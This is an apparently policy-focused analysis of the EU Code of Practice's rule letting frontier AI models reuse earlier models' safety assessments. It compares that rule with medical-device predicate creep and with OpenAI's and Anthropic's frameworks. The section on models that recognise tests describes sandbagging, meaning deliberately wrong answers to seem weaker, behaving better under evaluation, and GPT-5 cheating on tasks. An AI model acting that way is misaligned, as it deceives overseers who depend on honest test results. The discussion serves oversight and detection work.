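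Vanschoren's main proposal is a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability tests with safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful outputs or behaves dangerously. Vanschoren reasons that high capability does not always mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still be dangerous. To keep costs down, every model would first take a cheap capability test and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a capability threshold, showed warning signs or were meant for high-risk uses would need more extensive safety testing.

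This supports the idea behind the similarly safe or safer rule, since weaker models would generally get lighter treatment. But even the weakest models would take some tests of behaviour, which point (2) does not require. A developer could add such tests by running safety benchmarks on both models and applying a non-inferiority test to the rate of harmful responses. If the reference model helped with 2% of dangerous requests, for example, the developer could set a margin of half a percentage point and test whether the candidate's rate exceeded the reference model's by less than that.

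## Capability gains that light-weight benchmarks can miss

With enough questions and a limit fixed in advance, a developer can show that its candidate is no better than the reference model on those questions under those conditions. The candidate may still be more capable. The developer may have brought out only part of its ability, or tested a different skill from the one an attacker needs. The candidate may also have detected the test and underperformed. On long tasks, even a one-percentage-point gain in the success rate at each step can greatly improve the chance of finishing.

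### Unequal elicitation

A model's score depends on the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing power that testers allow. It also depends on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its work from step to step. According to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of government research by the trade association techUK, scaffolding is still a key factor in advancing what the best AI systems can do.

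METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* illustrates how much work a serious test involves. METR first chooses a scaffold and adjusts it on a small set of development tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons. It then makes six attempts at each task in a separate, larger set, for a total of about 1,000 attempts. Reviewers look for cheating and check that the model had enough room to work. The attempts could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

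A developer that has sold its reference model for a year has had plenty of time to find the best prompts and tools for it. It may have had the candidate for only a few weeks. If it tests each model with the best setup it knows, the candidate's score will probably fall further short of what the model can really do. The error in the comparison is the difference between the two shortfalls:

apparent gain = true gain − (candidate's shortfall − reference's shortfall)

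Suppose that, with thorough testing, the reference model would score 60% on a hacking benchmark and the candidate 68%. A quick test might understate the reference model's score by 8 points and the candidate's by 10, which would shrink the measured gap from 8 points to 6.

| How the developer tests the models | Reference | Candidate | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference thoroughly, candidate quickly | 60% | 58% | −2 points |
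| Both quickly | 52% | 58% | +6 points |
| Both thoroughly | 60% | 68% | +8 points |

In the top row, the candidate seems slightly weaker but is much stronger. More questions would not help. With 6,500 questions per model, the 95% upper bound on the candidate's gain would be about −0.6 points, so the developer would be more confident that the candidate is weaker.

Using a quick test for both models removes most of the error in this example, but some remains because the candidate gains more than the reference from thorough testing. This could happen if the candidate was trained to use tools or reason at length and the quick test allows neither. The developer can also make the reference look too weak by retesting it with a scaffold built for the candidate, in which case the candidate may fail a comparison it should have passed. A developer that wants its candidate to qualify has more reason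 to correct this error than one that helps the candidate pass.

Allowing extra attempts is one of the simplest forms of elicitation, and its effect varies between models. METR found that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, it would solve 50% of all the tasks in one attempt and about 66% in five. A model with an even chance on every task would also solve 50% in one attempt, but 97% in five. A benchmark that allows one attempt would give both models the same score.

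The Code mainly protects against this problem by applying its elicitation duties to the benchmarks in point (2) as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists adapting the computing power and scaffolding, and fine-tuning the model, among its examples of suitable methods. The Institute compared eight developers' practice with the Code's standard. The methods in their reports included flexible limits on text length in cyber tests and counting success within five attempts in CBRN tests.

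A developer that meets these duties for both models will avoid most of the bias, but its test may no longer be light-weight. As a compromise, it could do the elicitation work once for each model on a small set of development tasks, then run the short benchmark using the setup found for each. The developer should also try the candidate's new scaffold on the reference and the reference's well-tested prompts on the candidate.

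### From benchmark scores to dangerous tasks

A general test may not measure the ability that makes a model dangerous. Vanschoren gives the example of a reasoning benchmark that misses a model's ability to synthesise dangerous biological information, while a test designed for CBRN risks would reveal it. Even the risk-specific benchmarks in point (2), if they are quick, tend to test knowledge or use short exercises, while real attacks involve long projects that require the attacker to plan and recover from mistakes.

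*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can roughly rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A small increase in score could mean a huge gain in real ability, or almost none. This matters little for the core of point (2), which concerns only which model scores higher. It is a bigger problem for the allowance for minor increases, because a developer that accepts a 2-point gain has to know roughly how much real ability those points represent.

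Data on longer tasks support this caution. METR's "50% time horizon", the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score, with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which implies predictions of roughly nine and six hours.

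Here the general scores overstated the models' ability to do real work, which is the opposite of the concern about point (2). If the scores overstate both models' ability equally, the error largely cancels out when a developer compares them. But because the scores track performance so loosely, two models with equal scores could still differ in how well they do real work. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of scoring it automatically. A candidate that handles messy tasks better could therefore be more useful to an attacker, even if its benchmark scores barely change.

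The best evidence of a model's capability for cyber offence comes from exercises in which it has to break into a realistic system and choose its own next steps. Software benchmarks are an imperfect substitute. When METR measured time horizons in fields other than software, it found similar exponential growth but different horizons. If a developer sees its candidate model improve at programming, it has good reason to suspect that the model has also improved at hacking, but it cannot tell by how much.

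Capability gains in biology are even harder to measure. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on British government research on more than 30 advanced systems. According to techUK's summary, models' knowledge of chemistry and biology is now well beyond PhD level, and agents with tools such as search or code execution are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. If two models both know more than experts, a written knowledge test may not show which would be more useful in a laboratory.

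Human uplift studies measure more directly how much a model helps people. Researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well the groups do. A candidate could provide more uplift than the reference model with the same knowledge of biology, for instance by explaining the steps more clearly or detecting when the user has misunderstood. But these studies need many people. Suppose 15% of participants succeed with the reference model and 25% with the candidate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, researchers would need about 195 people in each group. Few developers could do this for every release, so the quick test is often the only practical comparison, even though it doesn't measure uplift.

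### Abilities that are getting harder to measure

METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a reference model from the frontier a year ago has about a tenth of the time horizon of today's best models. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now more than 24 hours.

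The report also covers tasks that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. On the design task, METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

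A quick automated benchmark could miss an improvement in a model's judgement, because it relies on answers that a computer can check. Judgement matters most for loss of control, because a model that chooses better research directions could contribute more to building its successors. A developer claiming similarity for that risk should have experts compare samples of both models' open-ended work without knowing which model produced each one.

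The strongest models are hard to tell apart even with long, expensive tests. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, compared with about five hours for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR has since added longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of the human completion times for the new set are estimates.

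Errors in those human times matter less for comparing two models than for placing a model in a risk tier. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results under different assumptions. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If a developer gives both models the same tasks, such an error shifts both horizons in the same direction. The developer may then correctly conclude that the candidate is no better than the reference but misjudge how close both are to a dangerous level.

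### Models that recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the Institute's tests, a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often detect its tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which adds that unrealistic data or tool responses can give a test away.

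Most benchmark questions look like exam questions, so a capable model will almost certainly recognise them as a test, but this does not in itself lower its score. The danger for point (2) is sandbagging, where the model also gives wrong answers on purpose. The 96% figure counts how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it changed its behaviour as a result, so it does not measure sandbagging.

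The finding is more directly relevant to the known differences in point (3). An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do, and a model that detects signs of a test can behave better than usual without giving any wrong answers. If the candidate recognises tests more often than the reference, it may seem better behaved even though its behaviour outside tests is no better.

Sandbagging would directly affect point (2), even if it were slight. Suppose the candidate can answer 75% of the questions but deliberately gets a tenth of those wrong. It would score 67.5%, below a reference model that scores 70% without sandbagging. To the developer, this would look like a plausible score for a slightly weaker model.

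Researchers have some ways to check whether a model is strategically underperforming. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing so (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. But reviewing a model's written reasoning depends on that reasoning being informative, and the AI Security Institute reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so a review that worked for GPT-5 may be less reliable for a candidate released in 2027.

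The same review found many instances of GPT-5 cheating. Cheating matters most when the reference model does it. If the developer counts that cheating as success, the reference score rises and the candidate can more easily stay below it and qualify.

A developer can also look for signs that do not depend on the model's reasoning. A weaker model should mostly miss the hard questions, so errors scattered among the easy ones are suspicious. A sharp rise in the score after a little fine-tuning on correct answers would suggest the model already had the ability. The developer can also compare scores with effective compute, a measure of training compute that also counts improvements in training methods. METR's template requires lighter-touch tests whenever effective compute doubles. If the candidate had four times the reference's effective compute and scores no higher, the developer should find out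 why before claiming the models are similar.

### Small gains on long tasks

A task with many steps can fail at any of them. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *s*, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all *n* steps is:

*P* = *s*ⁿ

A difference of one point per step then has a large effect on long tasks.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
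|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

A light-weight benchmark usually tests something close to a single step. A developer that treats scores within 2 points of each other as similar could therefore count a model at 97% and one at 99% as similar. If those scores were the models' success rates at each step of an attack, the stronger model would be nearly three times as likely to complete a 50-step attack and about eight times as likely to complete a 100-step one.

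By the same formula, a model needs a success rate of 98.6% at each step to complete half of all 50-step tasks, and 99.3% to complete half of all 100-step tasks. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the time a human needs, a model could double its time horizon, which takes the frontier about 3.6 months, while gaining only 0.7 percentage points on a test of single steps.

In real tasks, an agent can notice and correct a mistake, so one failed step need not end the attempt. This makes long tasks easier than the formula suggests, and it gives a candidate model another way to improve without scoring higher on single questions. Suppose two models each get 96% of steps right on the first try, but only the candidate can correct its mistakes, and it corrects half of them. Its effective success rate per step rises to 98%, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 13% to 36%.

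GPT-5's results are further evidence against assuming that each step succeeds or fails independently and at random. If chance errors decided most outcomes, the model would have had mixed results on most tasks near its time horizon, but it had them on only a third. On the rest, it apparently either had the necessary skill or lacked it. A one-point improvement in general accuracy might therefore change very little, while a new skill could turn a whole group of failures into successes.

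The effect of a small gain also depends on how long the tasks are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rose more steadily with task length. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

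This is moderately reassuring about risk tiers set at longer horizons. In METR's template, one example cyber tier begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Fithian's results give no reason to expect a sudden jump across that line, but progress is fast enough that a developer's models may cross it without one. If hacking horizons doubled as quickly as METR's software horizons, a frontier model with a four-hour horizon would be less than four months from the tier, which would leave little room for minor increases.

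### When a quick test is enough

The further a candidate is below its reference, the less these problems matter. An elicitation error of 10 points can reverse a 2-point gap but not a 25-point one. A larger gap in general scores also makes it less likely that the candidate is better at a dangerous skill such as hacking. The table shows how often it would be better at hacking if general scores and hacking ability had a correlation across models of 0.9 (very strong) or 0.7 (weaker but still substantial), assuming normal distributions. The gap is in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary between models.

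| Candidate's general score | Better at hacking, correlation 0.9 | Better at hacking, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the reference | 50% | 50% |
| 1 standard deviation lower | 7% | 24% |
| 2 standard deviations lower | 0.2% | 8% |

These correlations are only illustrative, and the figures assume a typical candidate. A small model trained specifically to find software vulnerabilities is not typical, and a low general score is weak evidence of how well it hacks. But for most small models, low scores on both a general benchmark and a hacking benchmark are good evidence that the model hacks poorly. The concern is weakest for a much smaller model with the same tools as its reference model and lower effective compute. The developer would probably learn very little from testing such a model for weeks.

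The concern is strongest when the scores are nearly equal and the developer has changed how the candidate works, for example by training it for long tasks or letting it reason for longer. Comparisons with a model from before July 2025 need particular care. A cheap model from late 2026 might match an old flagship on general knowledge and still be much better at working alone for hours, because that ability has advanced quickly since then.

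The developer's own evaluations of the candidate under Measure 3.2 should catch some of these cases. If they reveal a dangerous new ability, that counts as other reasonable grounds under point (3), regardless of the quick benchmark's results. The Code does not clearly require the developer to run the same long tests on the reference, but it should do so when the two models are nearly equal. The developer has to test the candidate anyway, so the extra work is one more set of tests on the reference, and it can reuse those results for later candidates as long as the tasks and elicitation methods stay the same.

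## How small increases add up over successive comparisons

A developer that correctly judges a one-point gain to be immaterial can make the same judgement about its next release, and the one after that. Whether the gains add up depends on which model the developer uses as the reference.

### Fixed and moving references

Suppose a developer allows each candidate to exceed its reference by at most *m* points. If it compares every release with the same reference, no release can be more than *m* points above it. If it compares each release with the one before, then after *n* releases the increase can reach:

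total increase = *n* × *m*

The frontier advances 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so one point is about 26 days of progress. If ten successive releases each gain one tolerated point, the total is about eight and a half months of progress. Appendix 2 probably rules out such a chain, though its wording is not clear on this.

The developer can also give a new model the full assessment and use it as the reference from then on. The table compares four policies over ten releases. It assumes that the developer has fully assessed the original model, that each release relying on a comparison gains as much as the policy allows, and that each fully assessed release is one point above the previous one.

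| Policy | Gain after ten releases | Largest gain over the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every release with the original | 1 point | 1 point |
| Compare every release with the one before | 10 points | 10 points |
| Compare with the one before, but fully assess the fifth and tenth | 10 points | 4 points |
| Fully assess the fifth and tenth, and compare the others with the latest fully assessed model | 4 points | 1 point |

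The last column covers only releases that relied on a comparison. Under the third policy, capability rises as fast as it would without full assessments, but outside evaluators see the model before the unexamined gain exceeds four points, or about three and a half months of progress. The fourth policy limits that gain to one point and still lets the developer move its reference upwards. Both policies work only if the evaluators judge the risk from scratch in each full assessment. If they only check that the model is not much riskier than the last one they saw, the full assessment becomes another comparison in the series.

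A fixed reference gives the tightest limit, but it soon goes out of date. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Mini, released in March 2026, scores 149.3 on the index, while GPT-5, the company's flagship seven months earlier, scores 150. At that pace, if a developer kept GPT-5 as its only reference, even its small models would soon exceed it.

Measurement error makes gradual increases harder to see. The scores of four successive Claude Opus models illustrate this.

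| Model | Release in 2026 | Index score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 154.1 to 157.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

Each model's interval overlaps with its predecessor's, but the first and last intervals are more than two points apart. Someone who treated overlap as evidence of no real difference would have accepted all three steps and missed a total gain of 6.6 points, equal to nearly six months of frontier progress. A non-inferiority test with a one-point limit would have rejected every step.

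More precise tests do not prevent drift. Suppose the limit is 2 points on a benchmark where the reference model scores 70%. With 6,500 questions per model, a candidate with a true gain of 1 point passes about a third of the time, so ten such candidates in a row would almost never all pass. With 65,000 questions, each passes about 99% of the time, and all ten pass about 90% of the time if the results are independent. These passes are correct because each gain is below the limit, so only the choice of reference model can limit the total gain.

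### The same problem in drug trials

Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep". A slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard against which researchers test the next one, and effectiveness declines over time (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*). *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original.

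According to the same paper, poor trial conduct makes the problem worse. If 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups become more alike, and the chance of accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. Weak elicitation can likewise make two AI models look more alike than they are.

*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine trials, recommends basing the limit at least partly on the original drug's placebo-controlled trials, rather than only on its result in a later comparison. An AI developer could similarly set a second limit, measured against the original model that outsiders evaluated. For example, it might allow a candidate to score one point higher than its immediate reference, but no more than two points higher than that original model.

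### Medical devices cleared by comparison

The United States has used a rule of the same form for medical devices since 1976. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before it plans to sell a device. The manufacturer must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology can differ somewhat. Manufacturers usually support the claim with laboratory tests and rarely with clinical data. The alternative, premarket approval, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

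The predicate may have reached the market through the same route, as may its own predicate, and so on back to devices sold before the 1976 law. Those devices did not have to meet any standard of safety or effectiveness. The Code treats models on the EU market before 10 July 2025 in much the same way.

A notorious case is DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices. Within five years of surgery, about 13% of patients needed a replacement or repair, over four times the rate for hip implants overall. DePuy recalled the device worldwide in 2010.

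Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have caught the problem. They found that the high failure rate was evident in Australian records after nine months, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Metal-on-metal hips should not have been on the 510(k) route for so long. In 1976, Congress intended high-risk devices to go through premarket approval and let them use 510(k) only temporarily, but 19 types of high-risk device were still using it in December 2012. The Code's exception for older models has no end date.

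Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, use "predicate creep" to mean the build-up of small differences over repeated clearances. They note that DePuy's ASR XL relied on "split predicates", meaning that the company compared different features with different earlier devices, none of which had the whole combination.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg also traced the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, through 50 devices in 15 FDA product categories, including ordinary surgical instruments and devices that destroy tissue by freezing it. The route thus allowed a large technological jump by combining familiar parts. But the researchers used product categories as a proxy for technical change and did not measure whether risk rose at each step. They also think laboratory testing deals effectively with small-scale creep in most cases.

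### Surgical meshes

Surgeons implant meshes to support weak or damaged tissue. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, studied all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. They traced these meshes back to 400 earlier devices, 97% of which descended from six meshes sold before 1976. A typical new mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations.

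Only one of the 77 cited a pre-1976 mesh directly. Most cited predicates that had entered the market only about four and a half years earlier. Each comparison therefore looked reasonably current, and people could see how old the underlying evidence was only by tracing the whole chain.

Twelve of the 74 meshes with known predicates (16%) descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious design or material flaws. Those three were on sale for three to five years before the recalls, long enough to become predicates for other devices. Zargar and Carr did not establish that the 12 descendants shared the flaws. They may also have missed some links, because the FDA's records did not identify the predicates in 128 cases.

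Links to recalled devices need careful interpretation. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* covers 2,118 hip devices, of which manufacturers had recalled only 34 (1.6%) for design problems. Yet 32 of the 51 most recent devices (63%) had a direct or indirect link to one of those recalls. When new devices have dozens of ancestors in common, many will share the same few recalled ancestors, even if their own designs are very different.

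The clearest example of a harmful chain comes from pelvic surgery. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) traced 61 devices back to two products, Mersilene Mesh and the ProteGen Sling. It found no clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time of approval. For the devices later tested in randomised trials, the first results appeared a median of five years after approval.

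According to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, the ProteGen Sling itself relied on Mersilene Mesh, a hernia mesh that no one had tested in the pelvic floor. Serious complications of the later pelvic meshes included erosion through the vaginal wall and perforated organs.

In 2012, the FDA ordered manufacturers of these meshes to carry out safety studies, and in 2016 it moved the meshes into its highest risk class. Heneghan and colleagues examined 119 of the 2012 orders and found that in 79 cases the manufacturer stopped selling the device instead. Only seven studies were under way, and none had reported results. Heneghan and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some devices, and the lead author disclosed work as an expert witness in a medical-device case.

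### Devices with recalled predicates

A manufacturer can use a recalled device as a predicate if the recall was voluntary and neither the FDA nor a court forced the device off the market. According to a research brief from the University of Minnesota, the manufacturer does not have to disclose that its predicate is under recall.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examines 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for cases with a high probability of serious harm or death. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those devices (44%) had used a predicate that also had a Class I recall. In a separate comparison with matched controls, devices whose predicates had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

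That is a large difference, but it does not prove that the devices inherited their predicates' flaws. A manufacturer with poor quality control might produce both a faulty predicate and a faulty successor, and some kinds of device are more dangerous than others even after matching. RAPS (2023) reported a common objection that companies routinely correct their products and many of these corrections count as recalls. The focus on Class I recalls answers that objection.

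Recall figures also don't show whether clearance by comparison is worse than full approval. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers devices from 2008 to 2017, found that 97% of recalls involved devices cleared by comparison through the 510(k) route, but most devices use that route. Over nine years, a 510(k) device had a 12.6% chance of a recall, compared with 32% for a device with premarket approval. Very few 510(k) devices had a Class I recall, the most serious type (0.9%, compared with 5.8% for devices with premarket approval). Devices that need premarket approval are generally riskier to begin with, so their higher recall rates don't show that full approval made them less safe.

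### The EU's rules on equivalent devices

The ASR hip reached the European market through a similar claim of equivalence, according to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*. The EU has since tightened its rules. Article 61 of Regulation 2017/745 requires clinical investigations for implants and for Class III devices, the highest-risk group, with limited exceptions. A manufacturer that wants to rely on a rival's device instead must meet three main conditions:

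- It has a contract that gives it full and continuing access to the rival's technical documentation.
- The rival's original clinical evaluation complied with the Regulation.
- It gives clear evidence of this to a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices before sale.

The manufacturer must also show that the two devices have equivalent technical, biological and clinical characteristics. In its guidance, the Medical Device Coordination Group (2023), which brings together national regulators, ranks the levels of access a manufacturer may have to data on each of these. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Regulation in effect ended equivalence claims for implants and Class III devices unless the manufacturer made both devices or had such a contract.

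These rules may be too strict. Amand-Eeckhout (2026) explains in a briefing for the European Parliament that the Commission proposed simplifying the Regulation in December 2025, after an evaluation found unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices. The proposal would drop the contract requirement but still require sufficient access to the rival's data. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, this change would probably make little practical difference because the remaining requirements are demanding.

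The proposed access rule resembles the Code's requirement of "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. The Code does not require continuing access, but a contract that provides it would help a developer learn of problems that emerge after a single look at a rival's model.

The larger difference concerns the original assessment. Under the current Regulation, a manufacturer can rely on a rival's implant only if the rival evaluated it under current rules, and the Commission's proposal would keep that condition. The Code has an equivalent condition only for reference models released after 10 July 2025, and it has no counterpart to the notified body.

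### How far the comparison holds

Chains can form much faster in AI than in medicine. If each new mesh came four and a half years after its predicate, seven generations would take about 30 years. The four Claude Opus models above came out about eight weeks apart, and at that pace seven generations would take just over a year. The hip's high failure rate was evident after nine months, by which time a developer on this schedule would have released four or five successors.

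Harm from AI may also be harder to count. A hip registry records every repeat operation, so an unusually bad implant eventually stands out. Common harms such as fraud might show up similarly, but an AI model that slightly raises the probability of a biological attack could be in use for years without any visible sign of the added risk. Developers therefore have more reason to limit drift in advance.

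However, a developer that has kept its original reference model can test it alongside each new candidate, using current benchmarks and better elicitation, whereas nobody can rerun a clinical trial on a hip implant from the 1950s. The developer therefore has little practical reason to rely on a chain of comparisons. The main limit is benchmark saturation.

AI developers can also correct mistakes more easily. A company that serves its model through an API can add a safeguard or withdraw the model within hours, while a patient with a faulty hip implant needs another operation. An open-weight model is more like an implant, because the developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. But updates can also contribute to drift, since each one is another small change that the developer may judge immaterial.

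The Code has some protections that the 510(k) route lacks. Its catch-all condition on other grounds for concern should exclude the AI equivalent of most devices recalled for dangerous flaws. The safety margin leaves less room for each increase, and the separate decision on the candidate's own risks uses capability tiers that stay the same when the reference model changes. If ten small gains take a model into a dangerous tier, the developer should discover this when making that decision, provided its own tests are good enough.

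The catch-all condition would have been less useful against the ASR XL. The Australian registry first reported the implant's high failure rate in September 2008, two months after the FDA cleared it. Short intervals between releases make it more likely that a developer will rely on a reference model whose problems are still unknown.

None of the device studies measured how much riskier each device was than its predicate, although they are often cited as evidence that small differences add up. They provide better evidence of two other failures. Manufacturers relied on earlier devices that no one had properly tested, and they put familiar products to new uses or combined their features without testing the result. The Code repeats the first failure in its exception for older models. Its condition on risk scenarios should catch new uses, and the Code should also prevent split comparisons if the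 developer has to use one reference model for each risk.

The main argument against chains of AI models is therefore that small increases can add up under any rule that allows them and lets the reference change. Zargar and Carr recommend that the FDA publish the full ancestry of each device, because reconstructing it from individual records takes so long. An AI developer could provide the same information in a few lines of its Model Report by naming the last externally evaluated model and listing its scores beside the candidate's.

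## How developers have relied on earlier models' assessments

Before the Code existed, developers already compared new models with old ones to decide how much testing to do, and they still do so under their own policies. At least one signatory, OpenAI, has also written the Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule into its published procedures. Those procedures do not name any model with that status or any reference model.

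The public cannot tell from published documents how often developers use the rule, because developers do not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that qualifies. A developer could use the rule for several releases a year without the public knowing.

### OpenAI's rule for six-monthly updates

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU Code. For EU purposes, the document is the public summary of the company's Safety and Security Framework.

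Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "considered similarly safe or safer" under Appendix 2.2. The summary does not mention using this status to avoid external evaluation, outside access after release or public reporting.

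OpenAI's summary also omits the condition that Measure 7.6 waives the update only if the model qualifies for every systemic risk identified. The omission may only be for brevity, but the condition would be hard for OpenAI to meet. Harmful manipulation is on the Code's list for every model, and OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. It has set no capability tiers for manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Without manipulation benchmark scores for both models, OpenAI could not meet point (2) for that risk and would need another reason to skip the update.

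OpenAI's commitment to lighter-touch evaluations is weaker than the duty in Measure 1.2, because OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them, for instance when it releases an updated model.

OpenAI is similarly non-committal about outside testers. It says it may consult independent evaluators, and that outside input may include stress tests of safeguards for models approaching a new risk tier. OpenAI's fuller framework may contain firmer commitments. The Code makes external evaluation the default for every model and every systemic risk, however far the model is from the next tier.

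### Measuring against a tier instead of a model

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs scalable evaluations and compares the results with preset thresholds that indicate the model may have reached a new risk tier. To decide whether it has, OpenAI also considers more expensive evidence, such as attacks by human experts and third-party evaluations. For cyber offence, the middle tier includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The top tier includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

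Like the Code's rule, this approach uses cheap tests to decide where expensive ones are needed. But it measures how far a model is from a fixed threshold, while the Code's rule measures how far it is from an earlier model. The two can therefore disagree about whether a model needs the expensive tests, as shown by these made-up scores on a hacking test where the next tier starts at 80.

| Reference model | Candidate | Does the candidate enter a new tier? | Could it meet point (2)? |
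|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | No | No, because the gain is large |
| 79 | 80 | Yes | Possibly, if a 1-point gain is immaterial |
| 85 | 85 | No, the reference was already there | Yes |

The first candidate is the most likely to cause confusion, because a developer used to thinking in tiers might consider it safe enough for reduced assessment when it is still in the same tier as the reference. Its risk may well be acceptable, but it is not similarly safe to a model that scores 40, so the developer still needs external evaluators.

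OpenAI's approach to uncertainty is more cautious than simply comparing one model with another. It treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. A developer that applied the same approach to Appendix 2.2 would not classify a model as similarly safe or safer whenever its tests were too imprecise to rule out a material gain.

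### Anthropic's changing triggers

Anthropic's rules have involved comparing models with each other from early on. Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic repeated its dangerous-capability tests every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's version history that it completed one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

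By May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect, two things could trigger a complete set of tests: a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last fully tested model, or six months' worth of accumulated further training and elicitation work.

How much progress this allowed depends on the pace of the field. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic illustrates normal progress with threefold yearly gains in both computing power and algorithms, which together increase effective compute ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month trigger would usually come first. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rises by about 7 points in six months, while the Code allows only minor increases.

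Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under version 3.4 (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months, instead of one for each release. It publishes a separate analysis of a new public model only if it decides that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy gives no figure for "significantly".

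| Rule | What the developer compares the new model with | What triggers more work | The additional work |
|---|---|---|---|
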